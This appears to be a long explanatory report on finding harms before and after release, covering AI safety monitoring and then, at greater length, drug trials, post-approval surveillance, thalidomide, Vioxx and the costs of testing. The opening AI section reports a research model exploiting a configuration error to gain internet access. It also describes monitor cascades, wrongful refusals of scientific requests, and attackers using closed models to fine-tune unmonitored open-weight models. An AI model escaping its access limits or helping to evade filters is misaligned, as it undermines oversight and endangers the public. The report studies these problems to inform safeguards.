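Before giving employees a model that can access the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and whether the monitors would notice unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further tests, examines the alerts from employees' use, and has outsiders test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. Employees' use lets the company find problems while relatively few people are exposed to them. It will miss some problems, since employees are unlikely to use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager or a criminal does.

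OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) set out the company's safeguards by stage and listed monitoring under the period after release. OpenAI already monitored some internal work then, and by August 2026 it had extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which sufficiently capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade in which probes check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's actions and reasoning in full. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

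OpenAI's new monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

No published figures show how many unsafe actions these monitors miss. The account also relies on OpenAI's judgement about what outsiders should learn. Employees can propose an incident for public disclosure, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements.

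### Computing, reviewers, privacy and refused researchers

OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, far more than Anthropic's newest filter probably adds. Anthropic's filter looks for one kind of forbidden content in a conversation, while OpenAI's investigators read long sequences of actions for signs of theft, sabotage or escape. A developer therefore can't use either figure to estimate how much computing monitoring adds in general. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

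As filters get cheaper to run, staff may come to cost more than the filters. Reviewers have to judge doubtful cases in many languages and specialist subjects, and some must read or look at disturbing material. The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on how many flags remain after the automated checks, so money spent on reducing false alarms is partly recovered through lower staffing costs. Emergency alerts also require staff who can respond at night and have the authority to stop valuable work.

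Monitoring reduces users' privacy. A filter can check an answer without storing it, but a search for patterns over several months works only if the company keeps the conversations and knows who wrote them. Stored conversations can leak, and a court may order the company to hand them over. Users who know that someone may read their messages might avoid asking about an illness or an abusive partner. A company can reduce these risks by using software to screen conversations and showing people only the flagged passages. It can also delete records after a fixed time, although deleting them early makes it harder to find harms that develop slowly.

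Filters are most likely to mistakenly refuse people whose legitimate work resembles dangerous work. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An average refusal rate of 0.05% does not show this unevenness. If all the wrongful refusals fell on the 1% of requests that concern biology and chemistry, one in 20 of those requests would be refused. A vaccine researcher might stop using the model, while most users would never notice the filter. Developers can exempt researchers whose identity and work they have verified, but verification takes staff time, and an attacker might steal an approved account.

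### Downloaded models

None of these protections covers downloaded copies of a model. Moonshot, for example, can monitor how people use Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service, but it cannot count the harmful requests answered by copies that other people run.

Open-weight models can also weaken the protection of closed ones. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model with the help of a more powerful closed model and close part of the gap in harmful abilities between the two. A more powerful helper closes more of the gap. If attackers ask the closed model only for harmless material, its filter has nothing to block, and they send their dangerous requests to the fine-tuned model, which nobody monitors.

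## Which drug harms were found before approval, and which only afterwards?

Many more new medicines are stopped for safety reasons during testing before approval than are withdrawn afterwards. But this testing regularly misses harms that are rare, slow to appear, or confined to kinds of patients who weren't in the trials.

### The stages of testing

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, to look for poisonous effects and choose a safe first dose for people. It then runs trials in people in three phases. *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the usual size of each phase.

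Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and which side effects appear quickly. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients for up to two years, and gives early evidence of whether the drug works and what its common side effects are. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It supplies most of the safety data and is the first with much chance of revealing less common harms.

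The company then applies to the FDA, which can approve the drug or refuse it and ask for more evidence. Phase 4 studies, done after approval, involve several thousand patients. At each stage more people take the drug, so researchers can detect rarer harms, but more people also suffer them.

### Drugs that testing stopped

Roberts, Pollard and colleagues (2013) reported that the drug company AstraZeneca had stopped more than 20% of its potential medicines for safety reasons in a single stage of toxicology testing before human trials.

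Other drugs fail late in development. *Failure of investigational drugs in late-stage clinical development* (2016) followed 640 new drugs through their main trials. Companies abandoned 344 of them, including 195 that did not work well enough and 59 (17%) that raised safety concerns. Two later surveys cited in *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* put the share of failures due to safety at 28% and 24%, but they counted only failures for which the company had given a reason.

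The FDA refuses to approve some of the drugs that remain. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA refused 151 of them at first. It had safety objections to 80 of those, 43 of which were still unapproved by mid-2013.

Not all of those 43 drugs were dangerous. A safety objection could mean that patients in a trial had suffered strokes or liver damage, or that the company had tested too few people or had not settled on a dose. Many of the 43 also lacked good evidence that they worked. The FDA objected to 39 drugs on safety grounds while accepting that they worked, and it later approved 24 of these, so about 15 stayed off the market mainly because of safety. In 11 of the refused applications, death rates in the trials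 had been higher with the new drug than with the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of those drugs during the study.

The FDA eventually approved 222 of the 302 drugs. According to Sacks and colleagues, only one of them, the painkiller valdecoxib, later left the market for safety reasons.

### Thalidomide in the United States

The best-known drug that the FDA kept off the market is thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors prescribed for morning sickness. It went on sale in West Germany in October 1957. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the US, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the rules at the time allowed a drug to go on sale automatically if the FDA did not decide within 60 days.

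Kelsey refused the thalidomide application because the company had sent mostly doctors' testimonials instead of proper clinical studies, and she refused again when it sent more of the same. Geraghty (2001) recounts in *Protecting the Public* that in December 1960 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about patients who had pain in their hands and feet after taking the drug for a long time. This suggested nerve damage, so she kept asking for better evidence. Her earlier research on rabbits also made her worry that the drug might act differently during pregnancy.

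Meanwhile, doctors in other countries were seeing babies with severely shortened limbs. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the defects to thalidomide. Germany and several other countries took it off the market, but about 10,000 affected children had already been born worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its US application in March 1962.

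Kelsey's refusals to approve thalidomide prevented a disaster in the US by delaying approval until doctors elsewhere had discovered the birth defects in their patients. Neither the FDA's review nor animal tests had revealed the defects. *Thalidomide-Revisited* notes that researchers had confirmed the drug's safety only in rodents. The case is therefore evidence for both demanding good data before approval and monitoring patients afterwards.

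Although thalidomide was not approved in the US, the company had given it to doctors to try on their patients. Nearly 20,000 Americans took it, 624 of them while pregnant, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. The FDA officially counted 17 affected babies, and about half of their mothers had taken thalidomide from abroad. Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide’s Secret History and Harms in the U.S* reports that Jennifer Vanderbes, while researching a book, found at least ten times as many people harmed in the US as earlier counts had suggested.

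### The rule of three

A trial with no cases of a harm does not prove that the harm never happens. Suppose a drug causes it in a fraction p of patients. Each patient escapes it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n patients in a trial escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a trial with no cases would become surprising, meaning that it had only a 5% chance of happening:

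(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could suffer that harm.

If a drug harms 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial of 3,000 has only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including even one case. A trial would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of at least one case. Among a million users, the drug would harm about 100 people.

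Most real trials are less likely to detect the harm. If half of the 3,000 participants receive a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and the chance of seeing the harm falls to 14%. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

One case may also not be enough to reveal a harm. Doctors might investigate a single case of a very unusual illness, but they would probably not suspect the drug if one elderly patient had a heart attack. Suppose 1% of such patients have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises their risk by a third. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect about 20 heart attacks with the drug and 15 without it. Chance often produces a gap of that size. Yet among a million such patients, the drug would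 cause more than 3,000 extra heart attacks a year.

### Slow harms, drug combinations and untested patients

The rule of three assumes that the harm appears during the trial and that later patients resemble those in it, but neither is certain. Canada approved a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin in 1992, and it stayed on sale for 21 years before it was withdrawn over a cancer risk. A trial of a few months or even years could easily have missed that risk.

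Trial participants also tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. In *How safe are new drugs?*, Lexchin (2014) points out that some trials begin with a run-in period before researchers assign patients to treatments. Researchers can use this period to drop patients who react badly, which makes the drug look safer than it will be in general use.

After a drug is approved, doctors may prescribe it to kinds of patients in whom it was never studied. The FDA approved cisapride for adults with acid reflux at night, but many paediatricians gave it to babies. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) cites reports that 24 of those babies died.

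Harmful drug combinations are especially hard to test for. A thousand common drugs make almost 500,000 possible pairs, and no company can run a trial of each. Terfenadine, an allergy medicine, could cause a life-threatening reaction in people who also took ketoconazole, which treats fungal infections. Lasser and colleagues found that the 1993 edition of a standard US drug reference had a boxed warning about the combination under ketoconazole. Terfenadine's entry had none until 1994, so a doctor who looked up only that drug in the 1993 edition could have missed the danger.

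### How often serious problems emerged after approval

Lasser and colleagues searched 26 annual editions of the *Physicians' Desk Reference* for 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. After approval, 45 of these drugs gained a boxed warning and 16 were withdrawn for safety reasons. Five drugs had both outcomes, so the total was 56 drugs, or 10.2%.

Many of those drugs had been on sale for only a few years when the study ended. To allow for this, the researchers calculated the rate of first events at each age, using only the drugs still under observation at that age, and combined the rates. They estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and a 4% chance of being withdrawn.

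Downing and colleagues (2017) found a higher rate in a shorter period. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that they studied 222 drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, a different set from the 222 studied by Sacks and colleagues. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications (public notices about a newly recognised risk) and three withdrawals. Lasser and colleagues did not count safety communications.

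Lexchin counted only withdrawals, and found that 22 (4.2%) of the 528 new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 had left the market by October 2013. Some of the 22 were not clearly unsafe. Two failed to show enough benefit, and regulators had concerns about how one company had run its trials.

Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients early on indirect evidence of benefit, and the company has to confirm the benefit later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) had some safety action afterwards. Of those 36, 33 had new entries in the ordinary "warnings and precautions" part of the label, but only six gained a boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons.

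Without the ordinary warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would count as having a safety action. That is close to the rate for similar drugs in Downing's study, which Fricker reports on the cancer news site ecancer as 21.4% for drugs against cancer and blood diseases. So most of the difference between 69% and 32% probably comes from how a safety action is defined, rather than from accelerated approval.

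Two other studies fit this explanation. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, counted every safety-related label change for 214 rare-disease drugs. They also found that 69% of the drugs had at least one such change, although companies withdrew none of them and only 3.7% gained a first boxed warning. Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, looked for withdrawals and safety letters to doctors in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK.

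| Study | Drugs | What counted | Drugs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexchin | 528 in Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 in the US, 1975–1999 | Withdrawal or new boxed warning | 10.2% |
| Zeitoun and colleagues | 185 in Europe, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal or safety letter in any of four countries | 28.6% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 in the US, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 32% |
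| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs in the US, 2011–2020 | Any of those, or a new ordinary warning | 69.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | 214 drugs for rare diseases in the US, 1999–2018 | Any safety-related label change | 69.2% |

The count also depends on which regulator issues the warnings. Only 20 of the 95 European letters and withdrawals were issued in all four countries. The French regulator issued warnings for 50 of the 185 drugs and the Spanish regulator for 21, although the drugs were unlikely to be much safer in Spain.

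### How long it took

Half of the withdrawals that Lasser and colleagues counted came within two years of approval, and half of all serious changes came within seven years. In Canada, the median time to withdrawal was 1,271 days (about three and a half years). In Downing's study, the median time to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years.

Some of these figures make discovery look faster than it is, because the studies leave out harms discovered after they ended. A study that ends in 2000 can include the withdrawal in 1999 of a drug launched in 1998, but not the withdrawal in 2010 of another drug approved that year. When Lasser's team extended its work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009, half of the boxed warnings had appeared after more than 12 years on the market, according to The Hospitalist. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a worldwide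 review, found a median of 10 years between launch and first withdrawal for drugs introduced after 1960.

### Reports from doctors and patients

Many harms are first discovered when a doctor notices something unusual. In the US, doctors, patients and companies can send reports to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. FDA reviewers look for patterns in these reports and decide whether to change the drug's label.

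Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that MedWatch receives reports of less than 10% of all harmful reactions. If a drug injures 100 of its million users, the FDA might therefore hear of fewer than ten. Those reports could be enough to link the drug to an injury as unusual as the limb defects from thalidomide, but probably not to heart attacks, because few doctors would suspect the drug.

A rise in reports of drug harms, like a rise in reports of AI incidents, does not prove that harm has increased. Lexchin notes that reports in Canada rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Canadian drugs are very unlikely to have become more than four times as harmful in that time. Reports also leave out how many people took the drug without being harmed, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them alone.

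### Health records and required studies

Linked health records can supply the missing numbers. The FDA's Sentinel system, in full operation since 2016, uses the records of insurers and health-care organisations that cover many millions of Americans. Each organisation keeps its own records in a common format. To answer a question, the FDA sends them all the same program. They run it on their own machines and return mostly totals, so the FDA does not have to collect everyone's medical files in one place.

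The program might compare the number of heart attacks among people who began taking a new painkiller with the number among similar people who began taking an older one. This can reveal a modest increase in a common illness, which individual reports would not show. But doctors may give the new drug to sicker patients. The program can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and earlier illnesses, but it can't adjust well for smoking or diet if nobody recorded them. Someone also has to choose which drug and illness to study.

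The FDA can also require a company to study a drug further after approval. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required studies of benefit included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. They suggest that actively looking for harms helps to find them. That is plausible, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses when it was already worried about a drug. In a separate comparison of drugs with and without requirements specifically about safety, the difference could be due to chance. Companies also don't always do the required studies. Lasser and colleagues complained in 2002 of an apparent failure to carry them out.

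### Vioxx

Decisive evidence of harm sometimes comes from a trial with a different purpose. Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, was meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. It went on sale in the US in May 1999, and Canada approved it that October.

Merck tested whether Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller, in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2000 the company learned that it did, but also that about 0.4% of the patients taking Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. No group had received a placebo, because these patients needed pain relief, so the difference could have meant that Vioxx was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

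Regulators added heart warnings to the Vioxx label in April 2002, two years after the VIGOR results. In 2003 it was nonetheless the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada, according to Lexchin.

Merck was also running a trial called APPROVe to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Its roughly 2,600 participants did not need a painkiller, so half of them could take a placebo. In September 2004 the results showed about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with Vioxx as with the placebo. Naproxen could not explain this difference, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September.

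Vioxx was on the US market for about 64 months, and the first strong signal of heart risk came after ten. Most of the delay was therefore after detection, in working out what the signal meant and acting on it. More reports from doctors would have helped little, since heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. A placebo-controlled trial designed in 2000 to measure heart risk might have settled the question sooner.

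### What a late warning proves

Trials had already revealed the harms that later took some drugs off the market. Before the bowel drug alosetron was approved, patients taking it had developed a dangerous inflammation of the colon. The FDA also approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin despite reports of heart-rhythm changes and two possible deaths. Both drugs were later withdrawn because of these harms. These were not failures of testing, because the FDA knew about the harms and either misjudged the risk or decided that it was worth taking.

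A warning may also appear long after the harm was discovered. Lasser and colleagues give the example of beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. Timolol's boxed warning about this appeared in 1983, metoprolol's in 1985 and atenolol's in 1987, while three similar drugs still had none. Each warning counts as a separate event, though doctors had known of the danger since at least 1983.

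*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender and colleagues, 2021) examined 83 antibody drugs. They had 55 separate boxed warnings, 36 of them present at approval. Of the 19 added later, 14 followed an ordinary warning about the same danger, typically by three and a half years, and five had no earlier warning on the label. These figures probably overstate how often harms were found early, because many of the drugs were new and the study left out those already withdrawn. But they suggest that regulators knew of most of the gravest risks at approval, and that many later boxed warnings were upgrades of existing warnings.

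A change in the number of warnings is just as ambiguous. In 1992 Congress passed a law to speed up drug approvals. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 21.2 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved before the law, and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. Hastier reviews or better surveillance could explain the increase, but the study could not establish the cause. Lexchin found that the share of drugs withdrawn in Canada stayed near 4% for 20 years, which is also hard to interpret. Testing and surveillance may both have stayed the same, or surveillance may have improved while testing became less strict.

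In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) examined seven treatments for sudden injuries that had worked in rodents and then won approval. They found major safety concerns after approval for six of them (86%), and treat these concerns as failures of animal research to predict what happens in people. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The sample is only seven treatments, and large lawsuits counted as a safety concern. The calculation also leaves out every drug that companies abandoned because it poisoned animals, which is where animal tests would have done the most good.

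Counts of harms found after approval always leave out the drugs that were stopped before it. Among the 640 drugs in late trials, companies dropped 59 over safety, and the FDA approved 230. If 3% to 4% of those 230 later left the market, as in the US and Canadian studies, that would be seven to nine drugs. Late trials would then have stopped at least six times as many drugs as surveillance later removed. The comparison is rough, because some of the 59 might have been acceptable with a warning. It also leaves out the drugs that companies stopped before late trials, and outsiders can learn little about most of those decisions. Even for the drugs that failed in late trials, companies published the main results in scientific journals only 40% of the time.

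## What did early and late detection of drug harms cost?

Getting one new drug approved typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and patients who might benefit have to wait while the company tests it. Finding a harm late can be far worse. By one estimate, the painkiller Vioxx caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the US. The cost per harm prevented is much harder to estimate for either approach.

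### The price of an approved drug

In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of each stage of development, mainly from companies' clinical trial contracts. The average successful drug cost $173 million. Laboratory and animal tests accounted for about $12 million of this, the three phases of human trials for $117 million, and the FDA's review for less than $3 million. Phase 4 studies, done after approval, cost about $41 million.

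These figures leave out the drugs that fail. About one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, so for every drug it can sell, a company pays for about eight phase 1 programmes at $7 million each. Counting failures at every stage raises the average cost to $516 million. Companies also wait years for income from this money, which they could have invested elsewhere. Including that lost return, which Sertkaya and colleagues assumed to be 11% a year above inflation, brings the total to $879 million.

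Phase 4 studies make up 24% of the spending on a successful drug but 4% of the $879 million. The second share is smaller because companies rarely spend phase 4 money on drugs that never reach the market, and they spend it when they already have sales. Testing after approval is therefore cheap for a company compared with testing before it, even when the studies are expensive.

Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, 2025) used the research spending that 268 companies reported in their accounts to estimate the monthly cost per trial patient. They then applied that cost to the trials of 38 drugs approved in 2019.

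| | Trial contracts, average | Company accounts, average | Company accounts, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the approved drug alone | $173 million | $369 million | $150 million |
| With failures and the cost of capital | $879 million | $1.31 billion | $708 million |

The average from company accounts is nearly twice the median because a few drugs were extremely expensive. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs lowers the average to $950 million. Mulcahy and colleagues also included trials for uses that the FDA had not yet approved, including some it never approved.

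An older, often quoted estimate of $2.8 billion relies on confidential figures from drug companies, which outsiders cannot check. In the study based on trial contracts, the full cost varied by type of drug, from $379 million for drugs against infections to $1.76 billion for painkillers and anaesthetics.

None of these figures is the cost of looking for harm. The trials also test whether a drug works, so a company would need most of them even if it already knew the drug was harmless.

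### Patients who waited

If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, each year of delay results in 1,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. A regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because the victims of a harmful drug can often be identified, while nobody can name the people who died waiting.

The Covid-19 vaccines are a recent example of how valuable speed can be. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of FDA regulation, describes the net benefits of their accelerated approval in 2020 as unprecedented. The makers still ran large trials. Pfizer's main trial had about 44,000 participants, far more than most drugs are tested on before approval. The makers saved time by overlapping stages and manufacturing doses before they knew the results, an expensive approach that governments helped pay for.

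### Peltzman's argument about the 1962 law

Strict rules can also prevent drugs from being developed. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in 1973. US law had required evidence of safety since 1938. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required companies to show that a new drug worked.

Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A model based on the earlier years predicted that the number would have stayed about the same without the law, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law.

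Peltzman found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that doctors would try a useless drug and then stop prescribing it, so if the law had blocked many such drugs, new drugs should have held their sales better after 1962 than before. He saw little evidence of this. He concluded that patients had lost much more from missing good drugs than they had saved on bad ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on everything they spent on drugs.

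McGuire, Nelson and Spavins commented on the study in the same journal, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), and the argument has continued since. One objection is that the number of new drugs might have fallen anyway, because chemists had already made the easier discoveries or because thalidomide had made companies more cautious. Other economists tested this by comparing the US with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but further in the US, which suggests that the law caused only part of the drop.

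A second objection is that doctors may keep prescribing a drug that doesn't work. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels review the effectiveness of drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 with evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many had sold for years, so steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated how much the law saved patients.

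The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of their value, since a minor variation on an existing medicine counts as much as the first treatment for a disease. The main change in 1962 was the requirement to prove that drugs work, so Peltzman's estimate can't be treated as a measure of the losses from safety testing.

### What Vioxx cost

About 20 million Americans took Vioxx in the five years it was on sale. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the harm in 2005. They used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care organisation, to compare Californians who took Vioxx with those who took other painkillers. They also combined estimates of the added risk with the number of US prescriptions, and concluded that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

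If 44% of these cases were fatal, the national rate the team cited, Vioxx killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people. At the 27% fatality rate among the Californian patients, it would have killed 24,000 to 38,000. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, objected that these were not real deaths but the product of a model with many assumptions. Nobody can say which patients would have had a heart attack anyway, but that is true of any drug that makes a common illness more common, so a count of confirmed victims would miss nearly all of the harm.

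Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, and in 2011 to pay another $950 million over how it had marketed the drug. The first settlement was large for Merck, but it comes to only $35,000 to $55,000 for each estimated case of heart disease. Many of those cases were fatal, so the amount is far below what patients lost.

Lost trust is harder to measure in money. Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value on the day it withdrew Vioxx, though the drop also reflected lost sales and expected lawsuits. Critics accused the FDA of ignoring warnings. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to require safety studies after approval and told it to build the health-records system that became Sentinel.

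Most of the harm probably came after the first warning. If the harm was spread evenly over the 64 months that Vioxx was on sale, at least 74,000 of the extra cases occurred in the 54 months after a trial first suggested a risk of heart attacks.

### Sentinel's budget

Sentinel is cheap by comparison. Health Data Management's *FDA post-market surveillance system enters next phase* reports that in 2019 the FDA gave the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute a five-year, $220 million contract to keep running the system. That is $44 million a year, about half of what Sertkaya and colleagues estimate for the phase 3 trials of one successful drug. Sentinel currently collects new data on about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, so the contract would come to around 30 cents per person per year.

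More recent figures are lower. In March 2026 the FDA awarded an 18-month contract worth up to $31.7 million, or about $21 million a year, to keep the system running, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts. These amounts exclude the cost of collecting the records, which insurers and hospitals already do for their own purposes, and the pay of the FDA staff who choose the questions and interpret the answers.

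The FDA does not publish a simple split between spending before and after approval. The *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* says the whole drug review programme cost $1.76 billion for the year, 77% of it from fees paid by drug companies. The programme covers reviews of new drugs, reports of side effects, and other safety work on drugs already on sale. The fees contributed $10 million to Sentinel, less than 1% of the programme's spending.

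Sentinel can also save money by replacing some separate studies of drugs already on the market. Such a study usually takes years and costs millions of dollars, according to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2019). DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System* reports that the FDA used Sentinel for more than 18 safety questions that it would otherwise have required companies to study.

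The FDA examined the cases in which Sentinel's standard tools were not good enough and found that most were due to gaps in methods or the limits of insurance claims. A claim shows that a patient went to hospital, but often not how ill they were or what a test found. Adding more detailed medical records would help but would cost more. In December 2025 the FDA and the drug industry were still negotiating how much to spend on the next version of Sentinel, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025).

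### Faster reviews after 1992

The 1992 law that sped up drug approvals is the closest thing to an experiment on speed. It let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to meet deadlines. The agency now aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average approval time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

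*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline, which included Vioxx, had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new boxed warning.

Withdrawals are so rare that the first figure could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant link. A 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

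The reason for the link is uncertain. Reviewers may have rushed, or difficult drugs may have taken them until the deadline to review. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems, and they had fewer. The deadlines also never forced the FDA to approve anything, because it can miss a deadline or refuse a drug.

Faster access to drugs might have been worth it even if deadlines caused some mistakes. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews gave patients and drug companies a combined benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion. They inferred this benefit from drug sales and then converted it into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, where one life-year is one extra year of life for one person, so these are not gains that anyone observed in patients.

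Philipson and colleagues compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that were later withdrawn. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

But the estimate of harm relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, which led the team to attribute only about 1,350 deaths to Vioxx. The team assumed that each person who died lost 16.2 years of life. On that assumption, 39,000 deaths from Vioxx alone would mean about 630,000 lost life-years, twice the highest estimate of the law's benefit, and even 24,000 deaths would mean about 390,000.

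This does not prove that the law did more harm than good, because Vioxx might have reached the market without it. If the review had taken 14 months longer, the amount by which the average review time fell, the FDA would have seen the first heart results before deciding. It might have refused the drug or demanded a heart trial. But it left Vioxx on sale for four and a half years after those results came out, so it might also have approved the drug with a warning. Whether ten years of faster reviews were worthwhile therefore depends heavily on what the FDA would have done about this one drug.

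We can also learn little from the experiment about how much testing to require, because the law mainly changed how quickly the FDA reviewed the evidence, not how many patients companies had to study.

### Were the promised studies done?

Approving a drug early is less risky if the company finishes studying it afterwards. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed 614 studies that companies had taken on in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, just over half of the studies were complete and a fifth had not started.

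The record is also mixed for accelerated approvals, where the follow-up study is supposed to show that the drug works. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished studies. For 35 of the 104, at least one study was past its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require companies to have these studies under way before it grants accelerated approval.

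Many required studies would reveal little about patients even if companies finished them. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that found nearly 90% of new drugs came with required studies, but only 31% of the requirements were for clinical trials or other studies that follow patients forward in time. Of the 110 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 37 had no requirement or agreement for a new study of this kind.

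Companies ran 600 trials anyway, covering most of those 37 drugs. Only 12% were limited to the use the FDA had first approved, and 60% tested the drug against other diseases. Half of the trials had 44 participants or fewer. By the rule of three, if no one in a trial of 44 people suffers a particular harm, the trial still cannot rule out a rate of about 1 in 15. Much of the $41 million companies spend on phase 4 studies may therefore go towards finding new customers for a drug rather than checking its safety.

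### The cost of each harm prevented

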